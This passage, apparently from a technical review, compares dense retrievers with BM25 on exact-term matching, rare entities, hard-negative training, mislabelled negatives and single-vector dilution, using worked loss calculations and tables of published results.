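A negative value means the retriever returns too few documents containing the word, and a positive value means it returns too many. Suppose a word appears in 80% of the relevant documents and 0.1% of the others. With natural logarithms, the ideal weight is 8.3. If only half of the retriever's first 100 results contain the word, the retriever's weight for it is 6.9, a difference of −1.4.

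One of their real examples is the query "does legionella pneumophila cause pneumonia". The ideal weight of "legionella" is 14.85, compared with 4.34 for "cause" and −1.12 for "does". The weight of "legionella" was 15.08 in BM25's results and 10.63 in those of a plain dense retriever trained with in-batch negatives. It was 13.65 for ColBERT and 13.42 for SPLADE, a model that assigns learned weights to individual words.

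Averaged over all terms on the web-search data the models had trained on, the plain dense retriever scored −0.26 and a better-trained one, TAS-B, scored −0.07, while ColBERT and SPLADE both scored 0.03. On a biomedical and a financial collection, the two dense retrievers fell further below the ideal, to −0.38 and −0.17. BM25 was further from the ideal than either of them by this measure. It overshot by 0.83 on the same collections, meaning its first 100 results contained the question's words more often than the relevant documents did.

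Matching was also worse for words that had occurred in fewer than 10 of the more than 500,000 training queries. On questions whose important words were this rare, nDCG@10 was 0.27 lower for the plain dense retriever and 0.38 lower for ColBERT than on questions with familiar important words. TAS-B barely changed. BM25 scored 0.1 higher on the rare-word questions, so they were no harder for word matching. The comparison used 42 rare terms and 37 questions, too few to estimate the differences precisely.

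### Top results that share no words with the question

Unlike BM25, a dense retriever can return a passage that has no word in common with the question. Hofstätter and colleagues counted how often this happens on about 49,000 MS MARCO queries. A pre-trained model with no retrieval training put a passage with no shared tokens first for 46.5% of queries. This fell to 163 queries after ordinary training on MS MARCO, and to 37 with TAS-B's training method.

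Annotators then judged those top passages and found 62% of TAS-B's 37 relevant, which leaves about 14 failures in 49,000 queries. TAS-B also outperformed BM25 on queries whose rarest word hardly occurred in the training data. For 472 queries, just under 1%, BM25 ranked the labelled passage first and TAS-B failed to find it, but annotators judged TAS-B's top passage relevant in 64% of those cases.

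This is the strongest evidence against the view that dense retrievers match words too little, but it has two limits. The test queries came from the same source as the training queries, and DPR also beat BM25 under that condition. And the token count detects only results that share no words with the question. It would miss the passages on George Mason and the surname Mason, because they share "Mason" with the question.

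### A dense model trained to copy BM25

Some researchers had argued that single vectors are inherently bad at exact matching. Chen and colleagues tested this by training a dense retriever to imitate BM25. They kept DPR's architecture and contrastive loss but changed the training examples. They used 37 million random Wikipedia sentences as queries, and for each one they treated BM25's ten highest-ranked passages as correct and five from the bottom of its list as negatives. The training used no human labels and took three days on 64 GPUs.

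They checked the imitation in two ways. First, they measured rank-biased overlap, which compares two ranked lists on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical) and gives more weight to the top places. On Natural Questions, DPR's overlap with BM25 was 0.10, and the imitator's was 0.51. Second, they shuffled the words of each question at random, which makes no difference to BM25.

| Model | Top-20 accuracy, normal questions | Top-20 accuracy, shuffled questions |
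|---|---|---|
| DPR | 77.4 | 69.4 |
| BM25 | 62.3 | 62.3 |
| Imitator | 60.9 | 60.8 |

The imitator had become almost insensitive to word order. It reached 68.4% on EntityQuestions, compared with 56.6% for DPR and 70.8% for BM25. Chen and colleagues averaged over questions instead of relations, so their figures differ slightly from those of Sciavolino and colleagues.

So a fixed-length vector can hold enough about rare names to match them nearly as well as BM25 does. At least for questions like these, then, the problem lies in the training rather than the vector. In the table, DPR also kept about nine tenths of its accuracy when the words in the questions were scrambled, so it relied mostly on which words were present. But it seems to match those words loosely, which does the most damage when a single rare word decides the answer.

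### Whether the gap survives in newer models

In 2021, BM25 beat dense retrievers on most of the tasks in BEIR, a collection of search tests from many fields, but that is no longer true. *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers* (2026) reports that Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a small recent dense model, scores higher than BM25 on 12 of 14 BEIR datasets. BM25 scores higher on the other two, narrowly on HotpotQA (0.633 to 0.614), whose questions need facts from more than one article, and by a wide margin on Touché (0.442 to 0.238), which tests search for arguments on debated topics.

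The same dense model lost badly on a different kind of collection. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BM25 Wins at Scale*, used *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026), which has 500 questions and a synthetic archive of 511,959 documents from an imaginary company, including e-mails, chat threads, tickets and wiki pages. They built 28 versions of the archive, from 1,144 documents to the full set, each containing all of the previous one. The smallest version held every document needed for an answer, along with 326 traps, which are documents about the same entity or topic as a correct document but with the wrong version, date or decision.

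Each retriever passed its five top-ranked chunks of text to the same language model, and a second model graded the answers. With 1,144 documents, BM25 scored 74.7 and dense retrieval 58.1. With the full archive, the scores were 50.5 and 29.9. BM25 already led by 16.6 points on the smaller collection, and the growth of the archive added only about four more. The crossover that Wang and colleagues emphasise is between BM25 and an agent that searches the files on its own.

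Wang and colleagues attribute BM25's lead to the exact terms in business questions and to trap documents that are close in meaning but factually wrong. Suppose somebody asks for the timeout setting in release 4.2 of a program, and the archive holds the notes for both 4.2 and 4.1. The two sets of notes would have nearly identical vectors, but BM25 gives "4.2" a high weight because it is rare.

Wang and colleagues ran two controls to test whether BM25's lead came from the set-up, each with about 150 questions on the 1,144-document and 2,254-document versions of the archive. When they paraphrased the questions, BM25 still led by 12.1 points on the smaller version and 10.2 on the larger. When they passed on ten chunks instead of five, it led by 13.0 and 15.4 points. The lead with paraphrased questions was smaller than the lead of about 16 points in the main experiment, so shared wording between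 questions and documents probably explains part of the lead, but not most of it.

The explanation about traps is less certain than the scores. The candidates for the traps came from BM25's first ten results or from a dense reordering of its first 200, so the traps are close in wording as well as in meaning. Wang and colleagues infer from the overall scores that exact matching is better at excluding the traps, but they don't count how often each retriever returned one. They also used a single small embedding model and chunks of up to 1,200 tokens, a length at which dense retrievers may miss an answer late in the text.

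Other recent tests suggest the same split between questions that depend on an exact term and questions that don't. *Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries* (2025) finds that embeddings scored lower than BM25 on 40% of single-entity queries and higher on 28%, but did better on more abstract queries. One error type it describes is a dense retriever missing a passage that contains the query's words verbatim. *RARE* (2026) tested collections full of similar documents. Dense retrievers beat BM25 on them, but by less in finance, law and patents, where the documents overlap most.

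Matching names against a database, with no question involved, illustrates this view most clearly. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) points out that dense vectors place "OKC" near "Oklahoma City" despite their different spellings, but may not place the typo "Montegomery" near "Montgomery". A retriever that compares short runs of letters does the reverse. Dense retrieval alone did as well on average when it could return more candidates, but it missed more matches among short names.

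### Whether the question contains the right word

Word matching is a reliable signal only if the question contains a word that picks out the right document. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Embeddings vs. Grep*, examined this in code search, where the task is to use a description of a change to find the files the programmer edited. One example compares two descriptions of the same change to pandas, a Python library. For the description written in the code's own terms, BM25 ranked the right file first and the dense retriever ranked it seventh. The other description, the programmer's original title, contained the words "DOC" and "docs", which matched a documentation file. For that description, BM25 ranked the right file eighth and the dense retriever ranked it first.

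Across Xue and colleagues' Python tests, the dense retriever led BM25 by 0.03 to 0.13 in nDCG@10 once BM25 could search whole files instead of short chunks. They then had a language model guess the function and file names that the description lacked, and added them to BM25's query. BM25's score rose by 0.11 to 0.19, and it moved ahead on all four sets of queries, though only one of these leads was statistically significant. The dense retriever gained much less from the same additions. Nothing they tried could predict which method would do better on a given query, and this uncertainty is one reason many systems combine the two.

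### Entities that embeddings miss

In *With Argus Eyes*, Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) tested whether some entities are hard to find whatever the query. They sampled entities from Wikidata and represented each by the first paragraph of its Wikipedia article. As queries for each entity, they used the paragraphs about the entities that Wikidata links to it. For example, the paragraph on Romanesque architecture should retrieve the paragraph on a church built in that style. Each target competed with 799 paragraphs that had no direct link to the query.

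An entity's Retrieval Probability Score is the share of its queries that put it in the first 50 results. A random ranking would give 50/800, or about 0.06. Contriever averaged about 0.11, less than twice the random level, and ReasonIR-8B scored considerably higher. A simple model could predict the score from the entity's vector alone, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.78 for the eight retrievers, so the misses are not just chance failures on individual queries.

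Taghavi and colleagues used those predictions to add short encyclopedia descriptions to documents that mention hard-to-find entities. This raised the retriever BGE-M3's score on a test of implicit facts from 21.1 to 36.2. Adding descriptions for the same number of randomly chosen entities raised it only to 23.1.

This finding shows that embeddings represent some entities much less usefully than others, which fits DPR's decline on rarer names. It doesn't establish that they fail to match words, because the queries are paragraphs about related things, which may not mention the target, and the study doesn't compare these scores with BM25's. For example, a paragraph on Romanesque architecture may share no rare words with one on a particular church.

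### How both views can hold

The evidence for the two views comes from tests that each miss the failure the other detects. In ColDeR's tests of single properties, both documents are about the entity in the question, so the tests can't show whether a retriever would return a document about a different entity. Sciavolino and colleagues scored EntityQuestions by top-20 accuracy, so ranking a distractor first doesn't lower the score if the answer is in the second passage.

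An invented example shows how one retriever could fail in both ways. Suppose a passage's score for "Where was [E] born?" is its name score, plus 0.10 if it states anyone's birthplace. An exact match scores 0.60 for a familiar name but only 0.25 for an unfamiliar one, which the encoder represents vaguely. Repeating the name raises the name score by 25%. Biographies of other people whose names look or sound similar have name scores between 0.05 and 0.30.

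| Passage | Score if the name is familiar | Score if the name is rare |
|---|---|---|
| Biography of E, naming E once and giving the birthplace | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Concert review that repeats E's name, without the birthplace | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| Biographies of other people, with their birthplaces | 0.15 to 0.40 | 0.15 to 0.40 |

For the familiar name, the review scores higher than the biography, which is a lexical trap. For the rare name, the biography outscores the review but ranks below some of the thousands of other biographies, which score above 0.35. BM25 would solve the second problem because the other biographies would get no score for the name. It might well fail on the first, since it also rewards repetition.

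The preference Fayyaz and colleagues measured for the question's spelling is compatible with this. A retriever can consistently score a document with the exact name above the same document with a variant, yet score both below a passage about another person. A consistent result in a paired test doesn't show how large the name's contribution is compared with the differences among millions of other passages.

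Both views could be tested against a search log. If dense retrievers match words too little, their wrong first results should usually lack the question's key name or term, and should lack it more often the rarer it is. A dense retriever that matched BM25 on rare names from outside its training data, without special training on that kind of question, would be strong evidence against this view. TAS-B came close to this, but only on queries like those it had trained on.

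If surface match outweighs the answer, the wrong first results should mostly name the right entity and be short or repetitive. The passages about Beep the Meep are evidence against that, but Sciavolino and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate failures, and three questions are too few to establish a rate. To test both views together, one could sort a few hundred wrong first results by whether they name the question's entity, separately for common and rare names. If the calculation above is roughly right, most of the wrong passages for common names would be about the right entity, and most of those for rare names would not.

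## The view that training never asks for the distinction

Chen and colleagues' imitation of BM25 suggests that the training examples largely determine how well a dense retriever matches rare names. Some researchers also attribute the lexical trap to the training examples. If the wrong passages in training are about other subjects, a retriever can reject them all by topic, and the loss falls almost to zero before the model has learned to separate an answer from a passage on the same subject. Machine learning researchers call this a shortcut, a rule that works on the training data but isn't the one the designers wanted.

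### A loss that topic alone can satisfy

The contrastive loss makes the argument easy to check. Suppose that a question has a cosine of 0.80 with its answer-bearing passage and 0.20 with each of 1,000 randomly chosen passages. At a temperature of 0.05, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{e^{16}}{e^{16}+1000\,e^{4}}=\log\left(1+1000\,e^{-12}\right)\approx 0.006$$

Now suppose that the corpus also holds a lexical distractor with a cosine of 0.85, which outranks the answer. If this passage is not among the training negatives, the loss is still 0.006. It would be the same if the distractor scored 0.60. If the distractor is among the negatives, the loss becomes

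$$\mathcal{L}=\log\left(1+1000\,e^{-12}+e^{1}\right)\approx 1.31$$

Training changes the model in proportion to the gradient, which measures how fast the loss changes with each score. *SimANS* (2022) gives the gradient for a wrong passage as proportional to its share of the sum in the denominator, and the gradient for the correct passage as proportional to one minus its share.

| Passage | Cosine | Share without the distractor | Share with the distractor |
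|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-bearing passage | 0.80 | 99.4% | 26.8% |
| 1,000 random passages, together | 0.20 | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Lexical distractor | 0.85 | | 73.0% |

Adding the distractor to the set makes the gradient on the answer's score about 120 times larger, and nearly all of the gradient that lowers scores falls on the distractor.

Adding more random passages is a poor substitute for including the distractor. It would take about 443,000 random passages, each scoring 0.20, to raise the loss to 1.31, and training would then lower their scores instead of the distractor's.

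This calculation shows what the loss allows, which may differ from what a model learns. All questions share the same encoder weights, so a model could learn from other examples that "why" goes with passages about causes, and apply this to the bridge example. "Never" is therefore too strong, but random negatives certainly put little direct pressure on the model to learn the distinction.

### How often a batch contains a distractor

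Negatives taken from the rest of the batch seldom include a distractor. If 100 of the 21 million passages in DPR's corpus are hard to tell from the answer, about one in 1,650 random draws of 127 passages will include one of them.

Xiong, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Nearest Neighbor Negative Contrastive Learning for Dense Text Retrieval*, compared the negatives used in training with the 100 wrong passages that the trained retriever scored highest. In-batch negatives had no overlap with these passages, and BM25 negatives had an overlap of 15%. The in-batch negatives also produced a loss and gradients close to zero, as in the calculation above.

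BM25 selects negatives that share words with the question, but 85% of the passages hardest for the dense retriever to reject were not among them. Xiong and colleagues add that the wrong passages their model retrieved were often related to the question in meaning and looked very different from BM25's mistakes. Training a retriever only against lexical distractors would therefore leave out many of the passages it is likely to rank too high.

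### Negatives from BM25 and from the model itself

Karpukhin and colleagues tested several kinds of negatives on the development set of Natural Questions. The table gives top-k accuracy in percent.

| Negatives for each question | Top 5 | Top 20 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 random passages | 47.0 | 64.3 | 77.8 |
| 7 BM25 passages | 50.0 | 63.3 | 74.8 |
| 31 in-batch passages | 52.1 | 70.8 | 82.1 |
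| 127 in-batch passages | 55.8 | 73.0 | 83.1 |
| 31 in-batch passages, plus one BM25 passage per question | 65.0 | 77.3 | 84.4 |
| 31 in-batch passages, plus two BM25 passages per question | 64.5 | 76.4 | 84.0 |

Quadrupling the in-batch negatives raised top-5 accuracy by 3.7 points, while adding one BM25 negative per question raised it by 12.9. The BM25 negative raised top-100 accuracy by only 2.3 points. The shortcut argument predicts this difference, because a retriever can put the answer in the first 100 by rejecting passages on other topics, but to put it in the first five it usually has to rank it above passages on the same topic.

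BM25 negatives worked badly on their own, and at 100 passages they did worse than random negatives. A model trained only on passages close to the question gets little practice at rejecting the rest of the corpus.

Xiong and colleagues went further and took the negatives from the model's own mistakes. Their method, ANCE, searches the whole corpus with the retriever during training and uses highly ranked passages without a relevance label as negatives. Re-encoding the corpus after every step would be too slow, so one group of processors re-encodes it with a recent copy of the model while another continues training. For each correct passage, ANCE draws one negative at random from the top 200 results.

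They compared the methods on MS MARCO by MRR@10, which averages, over all queries, one divided by the rank of the first correct passage, counting zero if none is in the top ten. Training with random negatives scored 0.261, BM25 negatives 0.299, a mixture of the two 0.311, and ANCE 0.330. On Natural Questions, ANCE raised top-20 accuracy from DPR's 78.4% to 81.9%. A simpler version of the idea, which *Boosted Dense Retriever* (2021) describes as common practice, is to train a retriever, collect its mistakes, discard it, and train a new one against those mistakes, repeating until the results stop improving.

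Hard negatives do not remove the problem, however. DPR trained with them and still lost to BM25 by more than 20 points on EntityQuestions.

### Hard negatives that are really answers

A highly ranked passage may lack a label only because no annotator checked it. MS MARCO has 8.8 million passages, with an average of only 1.1 labelled as correct per question. In *RocketQA*, Qu, Ding and colleagues (2020) examined the top-ranked unlabelled passages for 100 questions and found that about 70% were correct or highly relevant. If the passage at 0.85 in the calculation above is an unlabelled answer, the large gradient pushes it away from the question it answers.

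Qu and colleagues' results show how much this matters. Their retriever's MRR@10 was 33.32 out of 100 with random negatives shared across processors, and it fell to 26.03 when they added hard negatives from the retriever's own results. They then trained a cross-encoder and kept only the hard negatives that it gave a relevance score below 0.1. This filter, which they call denoising, raised MRR@10 to 36.38.

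For a question asking the name of the test for a ruptured Achilles tendon, the retriever's first result was an unlabelled passage that names the Thompson test. Without the filter, that passage would have been a negative. With the filter, the negative was the ninth-ranked passage, about measuring children's Achilles tendons with ultrasound, which is a useful training example because it is a lexical distractor.

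ANCE had improved on its baselines without such a filter, so unfiltered mining is not always harmful. The two experiments differ in too many ways to say with confidence why their results differ, but ANCE used one hard negative per correct passage, drawn from the first 200 results, while Qu and colleagues used four.

Karpukhin and colleagues avoided most of this problem by discarding BM25 passages that contained the answer string. That works for questions with a short answer, such as a name or date, but it would not work for "Why did the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse?", which many passages could answer in different words.

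Researchers are still working on this problem in 2026. *WebFAQ 2.0* (2026) takes 200 candidates per question from BM25 and scores them with a stronger model so that users can filter out likely answers, much as Qu and colleagues did. *CA-HNM* (2026) argues that a high rank and a missing label do not establish that a passage is wrong, and adds a check against explicit rules of the subject area. *Modular Expert Merging for Biomedical Retrieval* (2026) avoids mining by having GPT-5 write the negatives. Given the question, a correct passage and an existing negative, GPT-5 writes a new passage that keeps the question's words and topic but is irrelevant or contradictory, which comes close to producing lexical distractors on purpose.

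### Labels based on the answer

A more direct method is to label passages by whether they support an answer. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *ARHN*, using the language model Qwen3-32B on about 680,000 training pairs, each with up to ten hard negatives.

The language model first copies from each passage a snippet that helps answer the question, or outputs that there is none. It then ranks the snippets by how directly they answer the question. A supposed negative that ranks above the labelled passage is relabelled as correct. One that ranks below it but has a snippet is removed from the training set, because it may be partly right. Only passages without a snippet remain as negatives.

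On average, 1.6 of the ten hard negatives per question were relabelled as correct and 2.2 were removed, so nearly four in ten had some answer content by the language model's judgement. For the question "what are normal numbers for glaucoma", the labelled passage gives normal eye pressure as 12 to 21 millimetres of mercury, and two of the hard negatives also answer the question, giving 10 to 21.

Choi and colleagues then fine-tuned a small retriever, E5-base, on the corrected labels. Its average nDCG@10 rose from 0.508 to 0.521 on 16 BEIR datasets, and from 0.425 to 0.446 on the seven datasets outside its training data. Ranking whole passages instead of extracted snippets gave 0.516, so focusing on the answer helped slightly.

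The language model's labels are noisy. On 500 pairs of questions and negatives, its agreement with human judges was 0.373 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. A smaller language model, Qwen3-8B, relabelled or removed seven of the ten negatives, and training on its labels gave an average of 0.501, below the score without any correction.

If the training view is right, a retriever trained this way should rank lexically overlapping passages above the answer far less often, because every remaining negative looks relevant but has no answer. Choi and colleagues did not test this. They report BEIR averages, which combine many kinds of error, so a gain of 1.3 points could be consistent with a large change in this error or almost none.

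*Beyond Topical Similarity* (2026) also trains for evidence. Besides changing the labels, it chooses negatives that a reader could mistake for factual evidence and adds a training signal that directs the model's attention towards the words that provide the evidence.

### Answers that lie closer to wrong passages

The usual loss compares questions with passages but never compares passages with each other. Ren, Lv and colleagues (2021) argue in *PAIR* that this leaves answers and distractors too close together. Using the first 100 results for each test question in Natural Questions, they measured the average similarity of correct passages to the questions and to the wrong passages. With the usual loss, correct passages were on average more similar to wrong passages than to their own questions.

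Their remedy is a second loss that treats the correct passage $p^+$ as the centre of the comparison:

$$\mathcal{L}_P=-\log\frac{e^{s(p^+,q)}}{e^{s(p^+,q)}+\sum_{p^-}e^{s(p^+,p^-)}}$$

The numerator rewards similarity between the correct passage and the question. The sum in the denominator penalises similarity between the correct passage and the wrong passages $p^-$. Ren and colleagues gave this loss a weight of 0.1 and the usual loss a weight of 0.9, and used the combined loss only in the first stage of training. Afterwards the correct passages were closer to their questions than to the wrong passages.

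Removing the extra loss had a small effect on retrieval. Top-5 accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 74.9% to 73.6%, and top-100 accuracy from 89.1% to 88.8%. Removing the questions that a cross-encoder had labelled automatically lowered top-5 accuracy more, to 70.9%.

The bridge example shows one reason the extra loss may do little. Passage B has a cosine of 0.74 with the question and 0.56 with passage A, so it is already closer to its question than to the wrong passage. A still ranks first because its cosine with the question is 0.97. Separating the passages from each other helps only if it also moves A away from the question.

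Ren and colleagues' two published examples are not clear cases of lexical overlap misleading the retriever either. Asked which animal carries the H1N1 virus, the model without the extra loss ranked a passage about H5N1 first. Asked where the gall bladder is, it ranked a passage about the urinary bladder first. The wrong passages share general vocabulary with the correct ones but cover a different virus and a different organ. These errors fit this view no better than they fit the view that dense retrievers match exact terms too little. The similarity finding is also less surprising than it sounds, since two encyclopedia passages resemble each other in length and style more than either resembles a nine-word question.

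### Factual accuracy before and after retrieval training

Many recent retrievers start out as language models that encode a good deal of factual knowledge. In *Fact or Facsimile?*, Wu, Zeng and Ding (2025) asked whether this knowledge survives training for retrieval. They compared nine retrievers and three rerankers with their base language models.

The test, FACTOR, gives an opening text and four possible continuations, one true and three each with a small factual error. In one case, the true continuation says that a bill may have been known as a Telegraph Bill, and a false one says a Wireless Bill. Wu and colleagues took a language model's choice to be the continuation to which it gave the highest probability, and a retriever's choice to be the continuation whose vector was closest to that of the opening text.

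The original language models chose the true continuation 40.0% to 69.2% of the time. The retrievers in Wu and colleagues' comparison scored between 24.8% and 33.3%, and the rerankers between 39.0% and 48.0%. Random guessing would score 25%, so several retrievers were close to chance. ReasonIR-8B, which also failed Fayyaz and colleagues' combined test, scored 25.4%, while the language model it was built from scored 69.2%.

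Wu and colleagues attribute the loss to contrastive training, but the retrievers differ from the language models both in their training and in how the test determines their choices. A cosine between two separately encoded texts might not reveal knowledge that the network still has. Scoring the original language models by cosine as well would have distinguished these explanations.

Another of their results bears more directly on the shortcut argument. They added 996 continuations from other questions to the four candidates, and the accuracy of SFR-Embedding-Mistral, the best of the retrievers, fell from 33.3% to 26.6%. The three altered sentences alone had made it wrong two times in three, while nearly a thousand unrelated sentences lowered its accuracy by only another 6.7 points. One would expect this from a model that has learned to reject other topics but has had little training on near-identical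 texts that differ in one fact.

They also had GPT-4.1 reword the true continuations to be as unlike the opening text as possible while keeping the meaning. SFR-Embedding-Mistral still answered 400 of the 1,343 questions it had previously answered correctly (29.8%), and the reranker FollowIR-7B still answered 856 of its 1,934 (44.3%). The drop suggests that shared wording had decided many of the correct choices, but it probably overstates the effect. A retriever that is right only a third of the time gets some questions right by luck, and any change to the text would make it miss some of those.

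### A paraphrase of the question as a wrong result

The best evidence for the training view comes from an experiment that changed only the negatives. *Your Prompt Should Do More* (Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues, October 2026) studied embedding models that accept an instruction before the question, such as "Retrieve the answer to the question." The passages get no instruction. The instruction should move the question's vector away from texts that mean the same as the question and towards texts that answer it.

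Ordinary test collections rarely check this, because they contain passages but no restated questions. Myntti and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini paraphrase every question and added the paraphrases to the pool of possible results. For the bridge, a paraphrase might be "What made the Tacoma Narrows Bridge fall down?" An embedding model should give this paraphrase nearly the same vector as the original question, so Passage B can rank above it only if the instruction moves the question's vector far enough.

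Researchers tested Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B on SQuAD with three pools: the passages alone, the passages plus unrelated questions, and the passages plus one paraphrase of each test question. They then fine-tuned the model and repeated the test.

| Model and measure | Passages alone | With unrelated questions | With paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, Recall@1 | 0.724 | 0.685 | 0.014 |
| Fine-tuned, Recall@1 | 0.706 | 0.702 | 0.470 |
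| Original, Recall@5 | 0.918 | 0.892 | 0.778 |
| Fine-tuned, Recall@5 | 0.912 | 0.910 | 0.890 |

With paraphrases in the pool, the original model put the right passage first for only 1.4% of questions. Adding unrelated questions to the pool did little harm, so neither the larger pool nor the presence of questions explains the drop. The right passage was still among the first five for 77.8% of questions, so it usually ranked just behind the paraphrase.

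The fine-tuning used 75,018 SQuAD questions, each in two tasks. In one task, the instruction was to find a passage that answers the question, and the answer passage was correct; in the other, it was to find questions with the same meaning, and the paraphrase was correct. Each example had eight random negatives. In half of the examples, the correct result from the other task replaced one of these negatives, so the paraphrase became a negative when the instruction was to find an answer. Myntti and colleagues call these replacements query-side negatives. They used the contrastive loss with a temperature of 0.05, as in the calculation above.

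They also turned off a common safeguard that ignores any negative scoring too close to the correct passage. Developers use it to avoid treating unlabelled answers as negatives, but it would have excluded the paraphrases from training. It would presumably exclude many lexical distractors too, since they also score close to the answer.

Recall@1 with paraphrases rose from 0.014 to 0.470, while Recall@1 on the passages alone fell by 0.018. Scores on the 41 tasks of MTEB changed little on average. Most of the gain came within the first 5,000 training steps, or about the first 30% of the single pass through the data.

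As a control, Myntti and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with the same data and settings but without the query-side negatives. Performance with paraphrases did not improve. The gain therefore came from the added negatives, not from the extra training on SQuAD.

This result is limited evidence about lexical traps. A paraphrase shares the question's meaning as well as many of its words, and here the language model was told to use different wording. A model that ranks the paraphrase first may be responding to meaning, as its developers trained it to do. The bridge's passage A differs because it repeats the name without restating the question about the collapse. The experiment shows that training can teach a model to rank an answer above a text closer in meaning to the question, but it doesn't show what the same training would do with a passage like A.

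Results on other data are mixed. In a test covering eight languages, models had to find the translation of an English sentence, with an English paraphrase of that sentence added as a distractor. The scores of six of the eight embedding models fell sharply. The best Recall@1 of Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, over all instructions and languages, fell from 0.977 to 0.500. Multilingual-e5-large-instruct fell only from 0.994 to 0.954, and harrier-oss-v1-0.6b only from 0.988 to 0.956. Some single-vector models can therefore follow this kind of instruction without special fine-tuning. Myntti and colleagues suggest that a mixture of training tasks exposes models to more varied negatives.

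The improvement from fine-tuning on SQuAD hardly carried over to ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions with short answers. With paraphrases in the pool, Recall@1 rose from 0.000 to 0.003. There was little room for improvement, since the model's Recall@1 was only 0.059 before paraphrases were added. Even on SQuAD, the fine-tuned model failed to rank the answer first for 53% of questions when the pool contained paraphrases, and its development set scores stopped rising well before training ended.

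## The view that one vector cannot hold what makes a passage an answer

Some researchers think the problem is using a single vector per passage, whereas the training view assumes that one vector is enough and that better examples would teach an encoder to use it. These researchers think a vector computed before anyone asks a question keeps the general subject, which matters to every question the passage might answer, and loses the details that matter to only one.

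A single vector is most likely to lose track of which value belongs to which subject. Suppose one passage gives the opening years of two bridges as 1940 and 1950, and another uses the same words but swaps the years. If a word had the same vector wherever it appeared, mean pooling would give the two passages identical vectors, and they would tie on every question. Encoders adjust each word's vector to its context, so some of the pairing can survive. But *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) reports that pooled vectors often capture too little of it, along with word order and the scope of negation. *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* (2026) describes a "single-vector bottleneck", in which a high score can reflect overall relatedness but not the one part of the text that matters.

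### How other sentences dilute the answer

Under simple assumptions, one can calculate how much an answer loses by sharing a vector with other sentences. Assume that each of a passage's $n$ sentences has a vector of length 1 and that the passage's vector is their average. Assume too that the sentences are unrelated, so their vectors are mutually orthogonal (at right angles). The question has a cosine of $c$ with the answer sentence and 0 with the rest. Then

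$$\cos(q,p)=\frac{c/n}{1/\sqrt{n}}=\frac{c}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The numerator is the question's dot product with the average, and the denominator is the length of the average. With $c=0.9$, the passage scores 0.64 with two sentences, 0.52 with three and 0.30 with nine. A one-sentence distractor with a cosine of 0.6 therefore outranks an answer passage of three or more sentences.

The combined test in ColDeR comes close to these assumptions, because its evidence document surrounds the answer with eight sentences about an unrelated town. The sentences of an ordinary passage share a subject. Suppose instead that any two sentences have a cosine of 0.5 with each other, and that the question has a cosine of 0.5 with every sentence except the answer, where it is still 0.9. The score becomes

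$$\cos(q,p)=\frac{0.9+0.5(n-1)}{\sqrt{n+0.5\,n(n-1)}}$$

At nine sentences, the passage with the answer scores 0.73 and beats the short distractor. But a nine-sentence passage on the same subject without the answer scores 0.67. The gap between answer and non-answer was 0.40 for single sentences and is now 0.06. At 100 sentences it is 0.006, and a tiny difference in the other sentences can reverse the ranking. If the sentences of the non-answering passage have an average cosine of 0.51 with the question instead of 0.50, that passage scores 0.718 and the one with the answer scores 0.709.

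Real encoders do not average independent sentences, and training can teach them to give some words more weight, so these figures show only the direction of the effect. In *Sparse, Dense, and Attentional Representations for Text Retrieval*, Luan, Eisenstein and colleagues (2020) study the effect more formally, relating the number of dimensions to document length and to the margin, the gap between the right document's score and the scores of those ranked below it. They conclude that fixed-length vectors may be too limited for precise retrieval of long documents.

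### Tables that differ in whether they hold the answer

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Semantically Similar, Yet Not Answerable*, tested the claim on tables, because two tables can share a subject and all their column headings while only one contains the row that a question needs. One example is the question "In Q3 2023, which supplier had deliveries overdue by more than two weeks?" The right table lists suppliers for that quarter. The wrong one lists a single supplier's delays in other quarters, including one of 14 days, but it scores 0.89 and the right table scores 0.88.

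Tian and colleagues' test set, TCR-Bench, has 209 questions and 637 tables, drawn from public databases. For each question they made one target table that answers it and several siblings that don't. They made the siblings by deleting a column the question depends on, deleting 30% to 70% of the rows, or resampling the rows, always leaving out the evidence. A program then checked that no other table in the collection answered the question. The tables are long, at about 6,500 to 7,800 tokens. To prevent simple word matching, they also reworded the questions and column headings and rewrote many dates and numbers in other forms.

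They counted how often a model ranked any table from the right group first, and how often it ranked the target table first. Dividing the second count by the first gives the share of right-group first places that went to the target. The table shows their results as percentages, with each source table in one of three file formats.

| Model | Right group first | Right table first | Right table, given right group | Right table in first five |
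|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 62.7 | 18.2 | 29.0 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 68.4 | 17.2 | 25.2 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 67.0 | 18.2 | 27.1 | 66.5 |
| jina-embeddings-v4 | 64.1 | 16.3 | 25.4 | 54.1 |
| stella_en_1.5B_v5 | 52.6 | 9.6 | 18.2 | 34.0 |
| bge-m3 | 37.3 | 8.6 | 23.1 | 32.5 |
| gte_Qwen2-7B-instruct | 27.8 | 7.2 | 25.9 | 26.3 |

A model picking at random within the right group would succeed 22.1% of the time, or 29.8% if it never picked a table with a missing column. The models did react to missing columns, so the higher figure is the fairer comparison, and none of the seven reached it. The 95% confidence interval for Qwen3-Embedding-8B, 20.0% to 34.6%, includes both figures. Size helped very little. The 8B model has about 13 times as many parameters as the 0.6B model and put the right table among the first five more often, but ranked that table first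 equally often.

The scores within each group fit the second version of the dilution arithmetic. The average cosine distance (1 minus cosine) between two tables was 0.40 to 0.55 across the whole collection, but the median within a group was only about 0.1. The target outscored its nearest sibling for 21% to 29% of questions, and on average it scored 0.02 to 0.06 lower.

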